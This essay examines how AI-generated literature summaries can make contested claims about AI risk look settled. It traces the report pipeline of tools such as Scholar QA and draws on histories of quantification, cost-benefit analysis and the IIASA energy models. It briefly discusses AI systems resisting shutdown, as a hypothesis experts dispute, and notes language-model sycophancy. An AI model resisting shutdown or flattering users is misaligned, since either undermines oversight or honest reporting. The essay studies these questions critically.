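# How AI Summaries of Expert Opinion Lend Authority to Contested Claims About AI Risk

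## What does it mean for a summary to borrow authority?

An AI summary is a text in which a language model reports the contents of a body of writing, usually with citations. Researchers now get these summaries from specialised tools, such as the report generator in Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and from general ones, such as ChatGPT's "deep research" mode. Readers can check a summary of a settled topic against a textbook, but there is no textbook of settled answers for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers disagree about basic matters, and many of their claims concern systems nobody has built yet. A reader who wants to know how dangerous advanced AI is may therefore have to rely mostly on a report of what experts think.

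Suppose a policy adviser asks one of these tools whether experts expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown. The tool replies with a fluent paragraph that begins, "Most researchers agree that sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to resist shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal." Five citations follow, all to real papers that discuss shutdown. The adviser writes in a briefing that AI systems will probably resist shutdown, without looking into the question further. This example is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

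### Three questions in one sentence

The adviser has taken one sentence as the answer to three questions: what the five papers claim, whether experts agree, and whether capable AI systems will resist shutdown. Reading the papers answers the first. Answering the second requires deciding who counts as an expert and then asking a fair sample of them. That decision matters because people who work on alignment full time may well answer differently from machine learning researchers at large. Only arguments, experiments and eventually the behaviour of the systems bear directly on the third.

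Any combination of answers is possible. All five authors may expect resistance to shutdown while most of their colleagues, who have never published on the matter, doubt it. Experts can also agree and be wrong. The authors may have made a weaker claim than the paragraph suggests, for instance that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if it single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal and understands that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal. Someone can accept that claim without expecting any real system to meet its conditions.

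The claim that capable systems will resist shutdown is *contested*, meaning that informed people disagree about it and the available evidence does not settle it. When a claim is uncontested, confusing the questions of what experts write, what they believe and what is true does little damage, because the answers mostly coincide. For example, the boiling point that chemists report for ethanol matches both what they believe it is and what it actually is.

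The kind of source matters too, because different sources are evidence on different questions. A survey of opinion is direct evidence on whether experts agree, but it covers only the people who replied, on a certain date, to a certain wording. A summary also tends to reduce the range of answers to a single figure, which doesn't show how much the experts agree. A median answer of 10 percent can come from a group that largely agrees, with answers clustered around 10 percent, or from a divided group in which nearly half the members answer close to zero and nearly half answer 50 percent or more.

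A report negotiated by an expert panel records what its members could accept together. Agreement among people with opposed views is informative, though they may have reached it by making the wording vague. The text also doesn't show what any one member thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case based on the United Nations Population Commission, which divided the work on a 2002 report among its members. The report contained a combined statement about population trends in North, Central and South America. No member believed the statement, or had grounds for it, before reading the finished report, because each knew only a part. Philosophers dispute whether a group's testimony reduces to that of its members, but it is fairly clear that "the panel concluded" does not justify writing "the panel's members believe".

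Unlike a survey of experts, an experiment or argument in a paper bears directly on whether a claim is true, but the number of papers is a poor guide to whether experts agree. People write papers about problems they think are real. Someone who thinks the idea of shutdown resistance is confused will usually work on something else and not be counted, while one enthusiast may write six papers. In an AI summary, survey results, experiments and arguments can all appear in sentences that begin "Researchers believe."

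### When someone's word is evidence

*Warrant* is the support that evidence gives a claim, regardless of how confident anyone feels about it. *Borrowed authority* is credibility that a claim gains from the source or procedure that reports it, without any added evidence. If the adviser would have dismissed the shutdown claim in an anonymous blog post but accepts it in a tidy paragraph with five citations the adviser hasn't opened, the adviser's confidence has risen. Whether warrant has also risen depends on whether the paragraph's existence is itself evidence for the claim.

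Relying on other people's word is normally reasonable. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) reports that most philosophers regard testimony as an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only one that could give people as much knowledge as they ordinarily think they have. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is justified in relying on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists object that this permits gullibility, and non-reductionists reply that hardly anyone could meet the stricter standard. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel, for example, knows almost nothing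 about the stranger but seems justified in following the directions.

One point from that debate, that reliability varies by subject, also applies to AI summaries. A friend who is reliable on music may be much less reliable on politics. Similarly, an adviser who has often checked a tool's summaries of single papers and found them accurate has good reason to trust it on what a paper contains. That record is a weaker reason to trust the tool on what experts in a field believe, which the adviser has probably never been able to check.

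Three things make a summariser's word evidence: competence, honesty and access to the sources. Probability gives a compact way to see why. Let *R* be the report and *p* the claim in question. Then *R* supports *p* to the extent that the summariser is more likely to produce *R* if *p* is true than if *p* is false, that is, to the extent that the ratio

P(*R* | *p*) / P(*R* | not-*p*)

exceeds 1. An incompetent summariser may write the same thing either way, a dishonest one writes whatever suits, and one without the sources is guessing. All three failings push the ratio towards 1.

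The adviser's sentence is a single *R* with a different ratio for each question. The ratio may be high for "the five papers contain this claim", since the software had text from the papers to work with, but it is probably lower for "most experts agree", because nobody asked the experts. If the report bears on the truth of the claim only through expert agreement, it cannot be stronger evidence for the claim than expert agreement itself would be, and that agreement may not be very strong evidence when the claim is contested.

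Testimony can justify confidence without borrowing authority, even though a hearer always relies on the speaker's standing. A competent, honest and well-placed witness is more likely to assert a claim if it is true than if it is false, so the assertion is evidence for the claim. Testimony borrows authority when it raises confidence by more than the ratio of those two likelihoods supports, for example because it is fluent or has citations that would have looked just as good if the claim were false. The same sentence often gives a reader both justified and unjustified confidence, which makes borrowed authority hard for the reader to notice.

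Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that present AI systems have no such intentions. Bell proposes keeping the ordinary concepts and modeling an AI system as if it were a human testifier wherever the resemblance is close enough for the question at hand. Competence and access are easy to apply to AI systems, but honesty has to be redefined as something like the output being influenced only by the content of the sources. One other influence, which Bell mentions, is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

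A source may also be able to pass on knowledge without believing what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution, does not believe them, and teaches their content accurately. Her pupils arguably come to know that humans evolved, although she does not, because her lessons reliably reflect the textbooks. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues similarly that language models have no reasons of their own for what they produce, but can reliably pass on information that other people have already justified. This defence works well for settled facts such as the boiling point of ethanol. But nobody has finished establishing the justification for a contested claim, so even a reliable summary has much less justification to pass on.

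### How software makes the paragraph

Companies publish little about how their commercial tools work, but Ai2 has documented its own in detail. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) described a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), a second system, ScholarQA, built on that work and became the report generator in Asta. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) described the second system step by step. Other systems differ in their details, and deep research tools repeat the process many times, but the same six operations recur: search, selection, extraction, compression, composition and the attachment of citations. Each involves what a human reviewer would recognise as a judgement.

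Scholar QA starts its search by having a language model rewrite the user's question into two queries, one for a keyword search over abstracts and one for a search by meaning over passages from 11.7 million full-text papers. To do this, the model has to judge what the topic is. Researchers who worry about shutdown often write of "corrigibility", a system's openness to correction, but a sceptic may use neither word, and the search may then miss their work. When OpenScholar finds a paper on the web that is not open access, it uses the abstract instead, where authors have the least room for qualifications. Users of ChatGPT's deep research can edit the research plan before the work starts and restrict the search to sites they choose, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. They cannot see what a differently worded query would have found.

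**Selection.** Scholar QA retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, scores each for relevance to the question, and keeps the top 50. Relevance is not quality: a careless paper squarely on the topic can outrank a careful one that approaches it sideways. OpenScholar's ranking also adds in how often other authors have cited a paper, and allows at most three passages from any one paper. Those are defensible choices, and they are also a view about whose work deserves the space. Systematic reviewers face the same choices and write them down; their methods, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, include recording what they left out and what they kept. The reader of an AI summary usually gets a list of survivors. Even that list can be puzzling. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, found that the papers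 Asta retrieves and the papers it cites do not match, and suspect further selection that users cannot see. (Part of the mismatch may have a duller cause. Scholar QA can also cite papers that its search never found, if a retrieved passage refers to them. It then works from their abstracts.)

**Extraction.** A language model next copies, word for word, the sentences in each paper that help to answer the question, and drops any paper that seems to have none. This requires a judgement about which sentences carry the author's point. The model handles each paper separately, so this step cannot detect that one paper rebuts another. It is the most visible of the six steps, because clicking a citation in Scholar QA often brings up the excerpts. To see the paragraph before an excerpt, where the author may have set out the assumptions, readers have to click again and read further.

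The excerpts are then compressed into clauses. "An agent that single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown" becomes "AI systems will tend to resist shutdown", as if the missing words did not matter. The reader can detect the change only by comparing the sentence with the excerpt. Researchers have measured how often AI tools broaden claims in this way. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes deep research systems as storing, updating and pruning their intermediate findings over a long run. A qualification can therefore disappear several rounds before the final text.

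When Scholar QA composes a report, the model first outlines it as an ordered list of themes, without using the extracted quotes, and only then assigns quotes to themes. The outline therefore reflects the model's own picture of the debate. If the themes are reasons to expect shutdown resistance, experiments on it and proposed remedies, the outline has no place for a researcher who rejects the premise. When a theme attracts no quotes, the model writes that section from memory. Singh and colleagues allowed this because an earlier version, which had to stick to the quotes, discussed them instead of answering the question when the search had gone badly. The system is instructed to mark passages written from memory as "LLM Memory".

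The claim that "most researchers agree" first appears at this step. It need not be in any of the five papers, and the model may have inferred it from them collectively. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists kinds of statement that a trustworthy synthesis should keep apart, including reported observations, authors' hypotheses, findings from a single laboratory and the reviewing system's own conclusions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test whose instructions asked AI tools to make a similar distinction by labelling each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Labels like those would have shown the adviser that the opening sentence, which otherwise looks like a finding with five sources, was the tool's own.

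An AI system can add a citation after writing the sentence it supports, though readers naturally assume that the writer read the source first. In its last pass, OpenScholar checks its finished text for statements that need support and inserts any missing citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a cruder form, in which a model writes its answer and then cites whatever passage looks close enough. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) separates correctness from faithfulness, which the usual check does not distinguish. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the answer depended on the document. If a model already has "Berlin" as the capital of Germany and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but not faithful.

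This hardly matters for the Berlin example, but it matters a lot for the shutdown claim, because published papers support both sides of a contested claim. A model whose training disposes it to write "most researchers agree" can find a paper to cite for that sentence, and it could have found one for the opposite sentence too. An adviser who clicks through will find a real paper with a relevant passage. This confirms only what an author wrote, which is the first of the three questions, but the adviser is likely to come away more confident about the other two as well.

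*AI is (not) the new* (2026) contrasts this way of working with the encyclopedia, whose editors judged what was significant and could be held to account for it. It argues that language models separate authority from accountability, and that by smoothing many texts into one they create an appearance of consensus without any deliberation. The paper attributes this to frequency, because patterns that are common in the training text appear as claims. That explanation fits the sections a model writes from memory better than those it builds from retrieved passages, where ranking rules and an outline also affect the content. In both cases, readers have no editor to ask why the sceptics are missing.

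According to OpenAI, the user of a deep research tool gets a list of the sources used and a history of the activity that led to the report. Both record a procedure, and people have often trusted procedures more than they trust experts, hoping that fixed rules would keep personal judgement from affecting the result. Historians call this ideal mechanical objectivity. An activity history can show that a search took place and which pages the software opened, but it is much less likely to show why "some authors argue" became "most researchers agree".

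## Why do people trust numbers and fixed procedures?

People will often accept a figure from an official whose opinion they would have disputed. In *Trust in Numbers* (2020, first published in 1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argues that explicit rules of calculation spread where experts are weak and outsiders are suspicious. Experts who can't rely on being trusted are safer citing rules than their own judgement, because critics then have to dispute the rules. Porter offers this political explanation in place of the usual one, which is that other fields copied quantitative methods because they worked so well in the natural sciences.

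In a 1996 essay, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance". Members of a close-knit group can settle matters through tacit knowledge and personal trust, but strangers need a method they can follow without knowing anyone involved. In this argument, "objective" means impersonal rather than true, so an objective calculation can still be wrong.

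### Actuaries, accountants and army engineers

Victorian actuaries, who did the calculations behind life insurance, managed to keep the rules away. After some serious scandals, the British government tried to introduce standard accounting methods for insurance firms. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of Porter's book, describes how actuaries and accountants deflected the attempt. They offered their skill and judgement instead, and argued that too much openness would alarm the public for no good reason. In 1853 the actuary Samuel Ingall told a parliamentary committee that the best security for an accurate financial report was the character of the people who gave it. (Some colleagues disagreed. Thomas Rowe Edmonds wanted the data behind the mortality tables to be public, and met resistance.)

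American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s, and lost. Their spokesmen said that numbers alone often mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without uniform categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Investors lost something too, because, as Porter points out, a company's accounts can be legal but thoroughly misleading, yet auditors generally give no opinion in their printed statement on whether the firm is sound.

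If the subject matter alone had required rules, both professions should have adopted them. Porter argues that the British experts had the social standing to refuse them and the Americans did not. According to Hagendijk's review of the book and its reception, Porter similarly says that French public works engineers succeeded under the same pressure because they were an elite inside a centralised state. These comparisons are suggestive, but they can't isolate the cause, because Britain and America differed in much besides the standing of accountants, and the American dispute ran through the crash of 1929.

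The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and waterways, is a better test because Porter can follow one agency as its situation changed. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and it had little need of standard methods. Then the Flood Control Act of 1936 required that the benefits of a flood-control project exceed its costs. Porter saw the act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits", a phrase quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). The members who oversaw the Corps were eager to win projects for their own districts, so they had rarely questioned its calculations closely.

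The act also came with far more money, which brought stronger opponents. Utility companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads objected to canals. Both sent representatives to the hearings in Congress, where they made the Corps explain its sampling methods, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates. They seldom won, but afterwards the Corps found it much harder to defend a decision as a matter of discretion.

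Other government agencies gave the Corps more trouble. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a large dam, the Corps for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to the agency whose purpose offered the greater benefit, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials began to standardise the methods and brought in academic economists to apply them. On this account, the demand for rigour came from disagreement among bureaucrats, and the economic theory came later.

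Uniform methods still left room for judgement, often in places where fewer people would look. One example is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future benefits. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and yields $6 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those benefits are worth about $154 million today, or 1.5 times the dam's cost. At 7 percent they are worth about $83 million, which is less than the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) describes projects that Congress had authorised but that fell short of the executive branch's threshold at 7 percent, which left their funding in doubt.

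### What outsiders gain from rules

Some readers have taken Porter's account as an exposé, but it also credits published methods with giving opponents something to attack. A railroad can dispute a freight forecast, but nobody outside the Corps can do much to challenge an engineer's intuition about a river. Critics on the left often accuse cost-benefit analysts of seizing political power. Porter half agrees, but calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Officials involve economists in decisions because they assume that the rules leave economists no choice, so an analyst who is shown to have been creative is in trouble.

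Relying on people's character instead of numbers and fixed procedures also has risks, because people of good character may fail to collect the data they need. Ravetz describes the British style of regulation as closed, informal and paternalistic, and blames the country's "mad cow" epidemic largely on official complacency, including a failure to keep a database of affected herds. This is one example, chosen by a reviewer.

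Statistics has a similar history. Physicists were not the first to adopt formal tests of significance, which are rules for deciding when a result is unlikely to be chance. The tests entered psychology through educational testing and parapsychology, and parapsychology's claims were so suspect that it needed every sign of objectivity it could get. The American psychologists' publication manual once told authors to treat a test result like an income tax return and take what was coming to them, but no more. Ronald Fisher's approach to testing competed with that of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and Bayesians later criticised both. Social scientists wrote their own textbooks, which mixed the rival approaches and presented the result simply as statistics. Students learned that there was one correct procedure, although the inventors of the procedures disagreed. A summary that reports a live dispute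 as what "researchers believe" hides disagreement in much the same way.

Porter's thesis has had a mixed reception. Hagendijk notes that the book drew more than 40 reviews and that some reviewers despised it. One difficulty is that the public does not always trust numbers. *A 'good, average man'*, a history of how insurers enrolled customers, argues that calculation played only a limited part in creating the market for life insurance, because buyers were fairly consistently cautious about statistical reasoning. I think this counts against the title of Porter's book more than its argument. The railroads did not trust the Corps's numbers either, but the numbers gave the two sides common terms for arguing despite their distrust of each other.

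A different objection is that the ideal itself is mistaken. Reiss, in *Struggling over the Soul of Economics*, argues that economics needs a new notion of objectivity that gives expert judgement a much larger role than it has now. Porter's last chapter gives this some support. High-energy physicists, whose field is among the most prestigious in science, rely heavily on detailed personal assessments of one another. They can do this because they know one another, but a policy adviser reading about AI from outside the field doesn't know the experts in this way.

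### When scientists distrusted themselves

In Porter's cases outsiders press people to follow rules, but Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's 2007 book *Objectivity* describes scientists who put that pressure on themselves. Their evidence is scientific atlases, books of reference images that taught anatomists, botanists and others what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers tried to show the ideal type behind the varied specimens, and told their artists to correct flaws such as a damaged leaf. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists saw such corrections as a temptation to resist. They wanted a camera, a tracing device or a strict routine to record the specimen, blemishes included. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

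Their best-known example is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops he saw by the light of a spark. His drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed the splashes in the 1890s, they turned out to be lopsided, and he realised that he had been treating the irregular ones as accidents and leaving them out. He hadn't meant to deceive anyone, but a rule against idealising would have kept him from making this mistake.

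A faithful mechanical image of one skull or one brainwave does not show a student which features matter. In the twentieth century, atlas makers therefore relied increasingly on *trained judgement*, the practised interpretation of an expert who has seen thousands of cases. Those who compiled atlases of X-rays and electrical brain recordings openly said that reading them took a trained eye. Experts now sorted and interpreted images made by machines, rather than returning to the ideal types of the eighteenth century.

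Atlases are a rather narrow basis for a history of objectivity, since many sciences have never had them, and their prefaces are better evidence of what scientists admired than of what they did. The sequence of ideals also looks too tidy, though Daston and Galison say that the older ones survived alongside the newer ones. They compare the concept of objectivity to an "improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2025) records that the journalist Vauhini Vara used that remark in an *Atlantic* article on OpenAI's approach to objectivity.

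### Unlike things on one scale

Before the Corps could compare flood control with irrigation, somebody had to express both in dollars. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this *commensuration*, converting different qualities into amounts of a common measure. In a 1998 essay, they argued that it changes what people can say about a choice. Once a flooded valley and a season's irrigation both have a price, they differ only in quantity, and people tend to leave anything without a price out of the discussion.

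Their essay draws on other people's case studies, but Espeland had also done one of her own, on the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona. The dam would have flooded land belonging to the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell. Planners could put a value on the land and offer compensation, but the Yavapai refused to treat it as something that had a price and saw the calculation itself as a misunderstanding of who they were. Economists usually reply to such cases that any decision to build or not to build makes the trade-off anyway, and that stating a price at least lets people argue about it. This is a good reply when the people affected can challenge the price, but it does not help much when they reject pricing the land at all and the procedure has no way to record that.

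The phrase "most researchers agree" similarly lumps experiments, surveys and arguments together. A cost-benefit analyst has to state a price for each item, but an AI summary usually doesn't give the weights it used, so a reader can't tell whether one experiment counted as much as two essays or twenty.

### Who doubts a technique?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people who had built nuclear missile guidance systems, and people who relied on or opposed them, for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The builders knew the weak points and were fairly uncertain about how accurate the missiles would be. Opponents, and supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were more doubtful still. The most confident people were committed to the missiles but had not done the technical work. They fall between the other two groups in their distance from that work, so a graph of uncertainty against distance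 dips in the middle. MacKenzie called this dip the *certainty trough*.

In 2005 the anthropologist Lahsen challenged this picture after interviewing climate modellers and observing them at work. The trough depends on a clear line between makers and users, which climate modelling lacks because the models come from many places and a scientist may build one part of a model while using the rest. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting a model's shortcomings, so working closely with a model can produce attachment to it as well as doubt. The trough is best treated as a pattern to look for in a particular case. Critics of the global energy models built at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, thought they had found something like it.

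An adviser with an AI summary seems likely to fall into the trough, being committed to using the tool but far from both the software and the research. The engineers know how the tool fails and the researchers know how shaky the findings are, but the adviser may never speak to either. Experts who pass on the output can make things worse. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) reports research by Virginia Leavell in which experts who over-amplified AI outputs risked creating illusions of certainty.

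### Do AI summaries fit the pattern?

On the surface, AI summaries fit this pattern well. They have no byline, keep an even tone and use much the same format whatever the topic. AI companies encourage this impression. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) states that ChatGPT should be "objective by default". *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that algorithmic predictions seem objective partly because they are numbers and partly because people imagine that the data "speak for themselves". The second reason could apply equally to prose with citations. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) goes further and treats the apparent neutrality of language models as a source of excess credibility, since every output comes from some position.

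Whether the credit is deserved depends on what "objective" means. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, propose replacing the word with four more specific virtues: transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. AI summaries do reasonably well on one part of consensus, taking account of existing work, because they can cover more papers than most people have time to read. Impartiality requires thorough consideration of competing views, but a summary may leave out sceptics if its outline is written before anyone has looked for them. Claims about AI systems that nobody has built mostly can't be checked against observable reality, whether by AI or by human reviewers.

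The comparison with the Corps is most awkward on transparency. AI companies do publish rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, comes with test scenarios for checking whether they do. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", and says that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. The Spec also includes rubrics for grey areas, where OpenAI does not want to pretend that a single mechanical rule exists. Readers cannot use the Model Spec to work out what ChatGPT will write about shutdown, in the way that the Corps's critics could take its interest rate and redo the sum.

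Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went further in this direction in January 2026, when it published a new "constitution" for its models. The company grants that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few for the highest stakes. For most purposes it prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules work badly in unforeseen situations. This may well be the right way to build a capable model, and it is close to what the actuaries told Parliament.

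In a common method of training AI models, a second model, called a reward model, scores each answer for acceptability, though readers never see the score. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) applies Porter's phrase "technology of distance" to this score. The comparison is apt in one respect, since the score replaces someone's discretion with a number. But the Corps had to defend its ratio in public, while a reward score is used during training and doesn't show whether a particular sentence is right.

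A fixed procedure should also give the same result twice. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) asked Google's deep research tool the same cybersecurity question ten times and compared every pair of reports. For each pair, they divided the number of sources that appeared in both reports by the number that appeared in either, so identical lists would score 1 and lists with nothing in common 0. The median score was just over 0.01, which means that two typical reports, each citing 79 sources, shared about two. The people, organisations and products that the reports named overlapped more, with a median of 0.12.

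This test put one question to one tool, and the reports could have agreed far more on substance than on sources, because different web addresses may lead to equivalent evidence. However, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) also found, from informal use, that the research tools of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave markedly different reports when asked the same question again.

Repeated runs of an AI agent can differ in their conclusions as well as their sources. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed identical data sets and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether financial returns were predictable. For three of the agents, two runs on the same data disagreed 12, 15 and 20 percent of the time. A fourth, the smaller model Qwen3-32B, was far less stable, and on data with a weak real pattern, three runs all agreed in only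 15 percent of cases. Analysing data is a different job from summarising papers, but the agents did no searching, so differences in search results cannot explain the variation.

*TaxoBench* (2026), which compared how AI models and experts classify research papers, gives a more reassuring result. When the models received a fixed set of papers, their scores hardly changed over three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points on one measure and about 2 on another. Scores varied more when the tools had to find the papers themselves. This suggests that much of the instability comes from retrieval, and that users can reduce it by supplying the papers. The outputs may still have differed between runs, however, since two quite different classifications can earn the same score.

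### The case against the comparison

AI summaries look like the product of a fixed procedure, but they rest on judgements that nobody can fully inspect and that may come out differently tomorrow. On this reading, they receive the trust given to mechanical objectivity without following the strict rules that earned it. A good case against that conclusion starts with Porter's own evidence that the rules were never very strict. Accountants made many unstated judgements behind their routine computations, and two federal agencies applied cost-benefit analysis to the same river and got contradictory answers. If trust depends on strict rule-following, the Army Corps of Engineers did not deserve it either.

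Hostile questioning constrained the Corps in practice, and AI tools are in some ways easier to question. An outsider can ask a tool the same question a hundred times, change one word, remove a paper from the pile and publish the error rate. Pykälä and Kaski needed little more than access to Google's tool to expose its instability. No railroad could make the Corps produce ten independent estimates for the same canal. No human reviewer will write the same literature review ten times from scratch either, so nobody can run this test on human reviewers, who might well be inconsistent too.

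Readers may also never have thought of AI summaries as rule-bound. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have written. People use a search engine because it usually finds what they want, and few suppose that its ranking is impartial. If they use AI summaries in the same way, accountants and army engineers are the wrong precedent. Historical evidence cannot establish how readers think of AI summaries, so answering this question requires experiments on readers.

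The point about questioning seems to me the strongest of these, and it holds for part of what a summary contains. A reader who doubts that a cited paper makes a certain claim can open the paper and check. Testers can check thousands of citations this way and report how often the tool gets them wrong. This constrains the tool, arguably more tightly than most human reviewers are constrained.

It works much less well for "most researchers agree", because testers have no answer key for a contested claim. Running the tool again produces another paragraph, which may differ from the first with no explanation. When the railroads challenged a freight forecast, someone from the Corps had to defend the method at the hearing, and the method became more explicit as a result. Critics could challenge an AI summary in a similar way if the tool had to state how many papers it had counted, what it had counted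 as agreement and which papers disagreed. Those figures would involve judgement too, but a sceptic whose work was missing would at least have something specific to dispute.

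## What happened when formal methods were brought into expert disputes?

The railroads that challenged the Corps of Engineers had to work from outside, one hearing at a time. In 1981 an analyst named Bill Keepin was able to study a much larger calculation from inside the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which used computer models to project the world's energy supply. He found that he could reproduce most of the projections with a hand calculator.

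This doesn't count against formal methods in general. A formal method is any written procedure for turning inputs into a conclusion, and some very simple ones have repeatedly outperformed experts. But a procedure can also just repeat the opinions experts put into it, while making them look better supported.

### Three models and 225 person-years

IIASA brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. Its energy study ran from 1973 to 1980, and more than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part at some point. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World*, appeared in 1981. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, counted over 225 person-years of work and gave what he called a conservative estimate of about $6.5 million for the research budget. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, gives about $10 million.

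The study described two scenarios up to 2030, a high one with fast economic growth and a low one with slower growth. Three linked computer models produced the figures for each of seven world regions. MEDEE-2 estimated energy demand from assumptions about population, economic growth and ways of life. MESSAGE then calculated the cheapest mix of fuels and power stations that would meet the demand, within limits on how fast each could expand. IMPACT calculated the investment, labour and materials this would take. In the report's much-reprinted diagram, IMPACT's results fed back into the assumptions about economic growth, and the cycle repeated until the figures were consistent.

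The team concluded that the world would need coal-based liquid fuels, large central solar plants and fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. It called these conclusions robust, and its leader, Wolf Häfele, presented them in what he described as "speech upon speech". Keepin calculated that the nuclear part alone would mean finishing a large power station every four to six days for 50 years.

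### Keepin's test

Keepin treated the three models as a black box and compared their inputs with their outputs. One input capped how much coal could be mined each year in a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia and a few other countries. The cap started at 550 gigawatt-years in 1980 and rose to 1,000 by 2015. Keepin assumed that the region would mine as much as the cap allowed, and his projection (550, 600, 650, 725 and so on) matched the models' output.

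For electricity, the inputs included a fixed cost per kilowatt-year for each kind of power station: $85 for hydroelectric, $136 for conventional nuclear, $143 for the breeder and at least $152 for coal. They also included a cap on how quickly each kind could expand. Keepin used as much of the cheapest kind as its cap allowed, then moved on to the next cheapest, until he had met demand. For the high scenario, his result matched the models' output exactly up to 2010 and stayed fairly close afterwards.

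He took the demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given, so his test covers only the supply side. He also stressed that much of the IIASA programme had little to do with the scenarios, and that many of the scientists involved disagreed with how the team had built them.

Keepin then looked into why breeders did so well. MESSAGE always selected the cheapest option, however small the difference. In the model's Western European and Japanese region, conventional reactors ran out of cheap uranium in 2005, and the price of uranium jumped from $66 to $110 a kilogram. Fuel is a small part of a reactor's running costs, so conventional nuclear electricity rose only from $136 to $146. This left the breeder, at $143, about 2 percent cheaper, and from then on the model built breeders as fast as the caps allowed.

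The date of the jump depended on how much uranium the team classed as cheap, and nobody knew the actual amount precisely. For Latin America, the team classed 1.6 percent of the total as cheap. Keepin calculated that in the low scenario, raising that share to 8.7 percent would push the jump past 2030, and the region would never build a breeder.

Analysts normally look for this kind of fragility with a *sensitivity test*, in which they vary an uncertain input and see whether the conclusion still holds. The IIASA report included a test on electricity costs, but it doubled the cost of every kind of power station at once, which left their ranking unchanged. An IIASA paper from 1975, on an early version of the model, had found that one technology's share could range from nothing to over 70 percent as costs varied, but the later reports did not cite that finding.

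Keepin ran his own test on the low scenario for North America. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 percent and the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 percent. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77 percent to zero, and coal's rose from 8 percent to 85 percent.

### The IIASA reply

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. The team had never meant to forecast. It used the models to keep a huge number of figures consistent across seven regions and 50 years, so that nobody could, for example, count on importing coal that no other region would export. They called this kind of modelling a craft. (Decades later Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, quoted that passage as "important wisdom".)

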